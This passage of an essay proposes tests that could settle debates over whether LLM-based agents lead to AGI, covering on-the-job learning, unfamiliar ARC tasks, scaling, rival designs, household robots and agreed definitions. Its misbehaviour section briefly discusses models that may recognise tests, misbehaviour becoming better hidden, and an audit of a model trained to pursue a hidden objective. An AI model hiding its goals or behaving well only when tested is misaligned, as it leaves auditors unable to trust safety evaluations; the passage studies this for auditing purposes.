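| Test | Result that favours the present recipe | Result that favours a critic |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in one job for six months | It improves about as fast as new staff | Sutton: it stops improving after a few weeks |
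| New interactive tasks with the same harness and a capped budget | Scores hold up in unfamiliar genres | Chollet and Marcus: scores fall sharply when the genre changes |
| Larger models trained by an unchanged method | Loss keeps falling and new abilities keep appearing | Marcus: abilities level off |
| An LLM-based agent and a rival design with equal data | The LLM-based agent catches up as data increase | LeCun and Friston: the rival keeps its lead |
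| A household robot in an unfamiliar home | A robot built on a foundation model approaches human performance | LeCun: it stays far behind without a different kind of world model |
| Misbehaviour as capability rises | Serious misbehaviour becomes rarer, even when models can't tell that it is a test | Bengio: it becomes more common or better hidden |

**Six months in one job.** Nobody appears to have published a trial that compares new staff, an agent that learns, and a copy of that agent that the employer resets every morning. Asawa and colleagues isolate the effect of experience, but on a benchmark rather than in months of real work. The employer would have to keep the same underlying model throughout, because an upgrade in the third month would look like learning. The result would also be ambiguous if the reset copy did 95% of the work properly, because the learning agent could then beat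 it by only five percentage points.

ARC Prize comes closest to testing models on unfamiliar tasks, with its private games and Standard harness. But Astra's runs were expensive, and developers had been able to study the genre beforehand. For a stricter test, the organizers would freeze the models and then commission games in several new genres that take people about as many actions as the old ones. Suppose people need 100 actions in both an old genre and a new one, while a model needs 110 in the old genre and 400 in the new one. Under ARC-AGI-3's formula, the model scores 83% on the old genre and 6% on the new one. A low score under a tight budget could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the run reached its spending limit, so the organizers should publish scores at several budgets.

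One test is to train a series of increasingly large models with the same method and track their loss. Developers almost certainly do this privately, because they use small models to plan large ones. If each model takes a tenth of the compute of the next, the smaller ones together add only about 11% to the compute used for the largest, so secrecy is a bigger obstacle than expense. Loss alone would settle little, since both sides expect it to fall. The developer would also have to give every model the same reinforcement learning and then test its abilities. If progress slowed, the cause could be either that the method was exhausted or that the developer had run out of fresh text.

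The V-JEPA 2 and AXIOM teams chose their own systems' opponents, and a neutral contest on equal data doesn't seem to exist. The organizers would first have to decide what "equal" means. An LLM-based robot controller has already trained on trillions of tokens, so counting them makes it look extremely inefficient, while ignoring them gives it an enormous head start. They could hold one contest in which both systems start from nothing and another in which both start in their usual state and receive the same new recordings. If a JEPA led after 60 hours of recordings but trailed after 6,000, LeCun could point to its efficiency and his opponents to its failure to scale.

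**An unfamiliar home.** RoboCup@Home, an annual competition, has tested domestic robots in mock apartments since 2006, and companies such as Physical Intelligence report trials in real homes. These tests don't separate a robot's intelligence from its hardware. One remedy is to have a person operate the same robot remotely. If the person completes 80% of the household's requests and the robot alone completes 30%, the hardware can't explain the difference. Success might still be ambiguous evidence about language models if the robot's controller began as one but learned most of its skill from millions of hours of robot recordings.

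**Misbehaviour.** Developers already compare how often each new model misbehaves with how often the last one did, but they design many of the tests and decide what to publish. A falling rate of misbehaviour could mean that models behave better or that they recognise more of the tests. Even if the rate halves, the number of incidents rises fivefold if agents do ten times as many tasks. Researchers can measure how much auditors miss by planting a fault in a model. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four teams found it. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data. Repeating this test with each generation of models would show whether auditors are keeping up.

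### Agreeing on the terms beforehand

Suppose that in 2029 an agent runs a company's accounts department without supervision. It consists of a network that predicts tokens, a code interpreter and a memory that changes some of the network's weights every night. Marcus, Sutton and proponents of scaling would all claim to have been right. Marcus could credit the interpreter, Sutton could credit the nightly learning, and proponents of scaling could call the whole system an LLM.

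They could prevent this by agreeing on a rule before the test. For example, they could count a system as an LLM if the network that chooses its actions learned mainly by predicting tokens in pretraining, whatever tools it uses. This rule would allow the interpreter. A JEPA that plans every action and uses a language model only to read instructions would not count as an LLM. If both networks chose actions, neither side would win. A bet with Sutton would also need a clause about weights that change during use, which he says LLMs lack.

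Proponents can loosen the definition of "AGI" by claiming it has been reached when a system passes a famous test, and critics can tighten it by demanding another ability after each success. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition limits this by setting the required share of tasks, the human standard and the maximum cost. The two sides would still need to agree on the judges, the date and the tasks to be judged.

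Forecasts should also include probabilities. A common way to score a forecast is with the penalty $(p - x)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2026, someone who gave it a 5% chance gets a penalty of 0.0025, while someone who gave it 50% gets 0.25. Amodei's "could come as early as 2026" is compatible with either probability, so it can't be scored this way.
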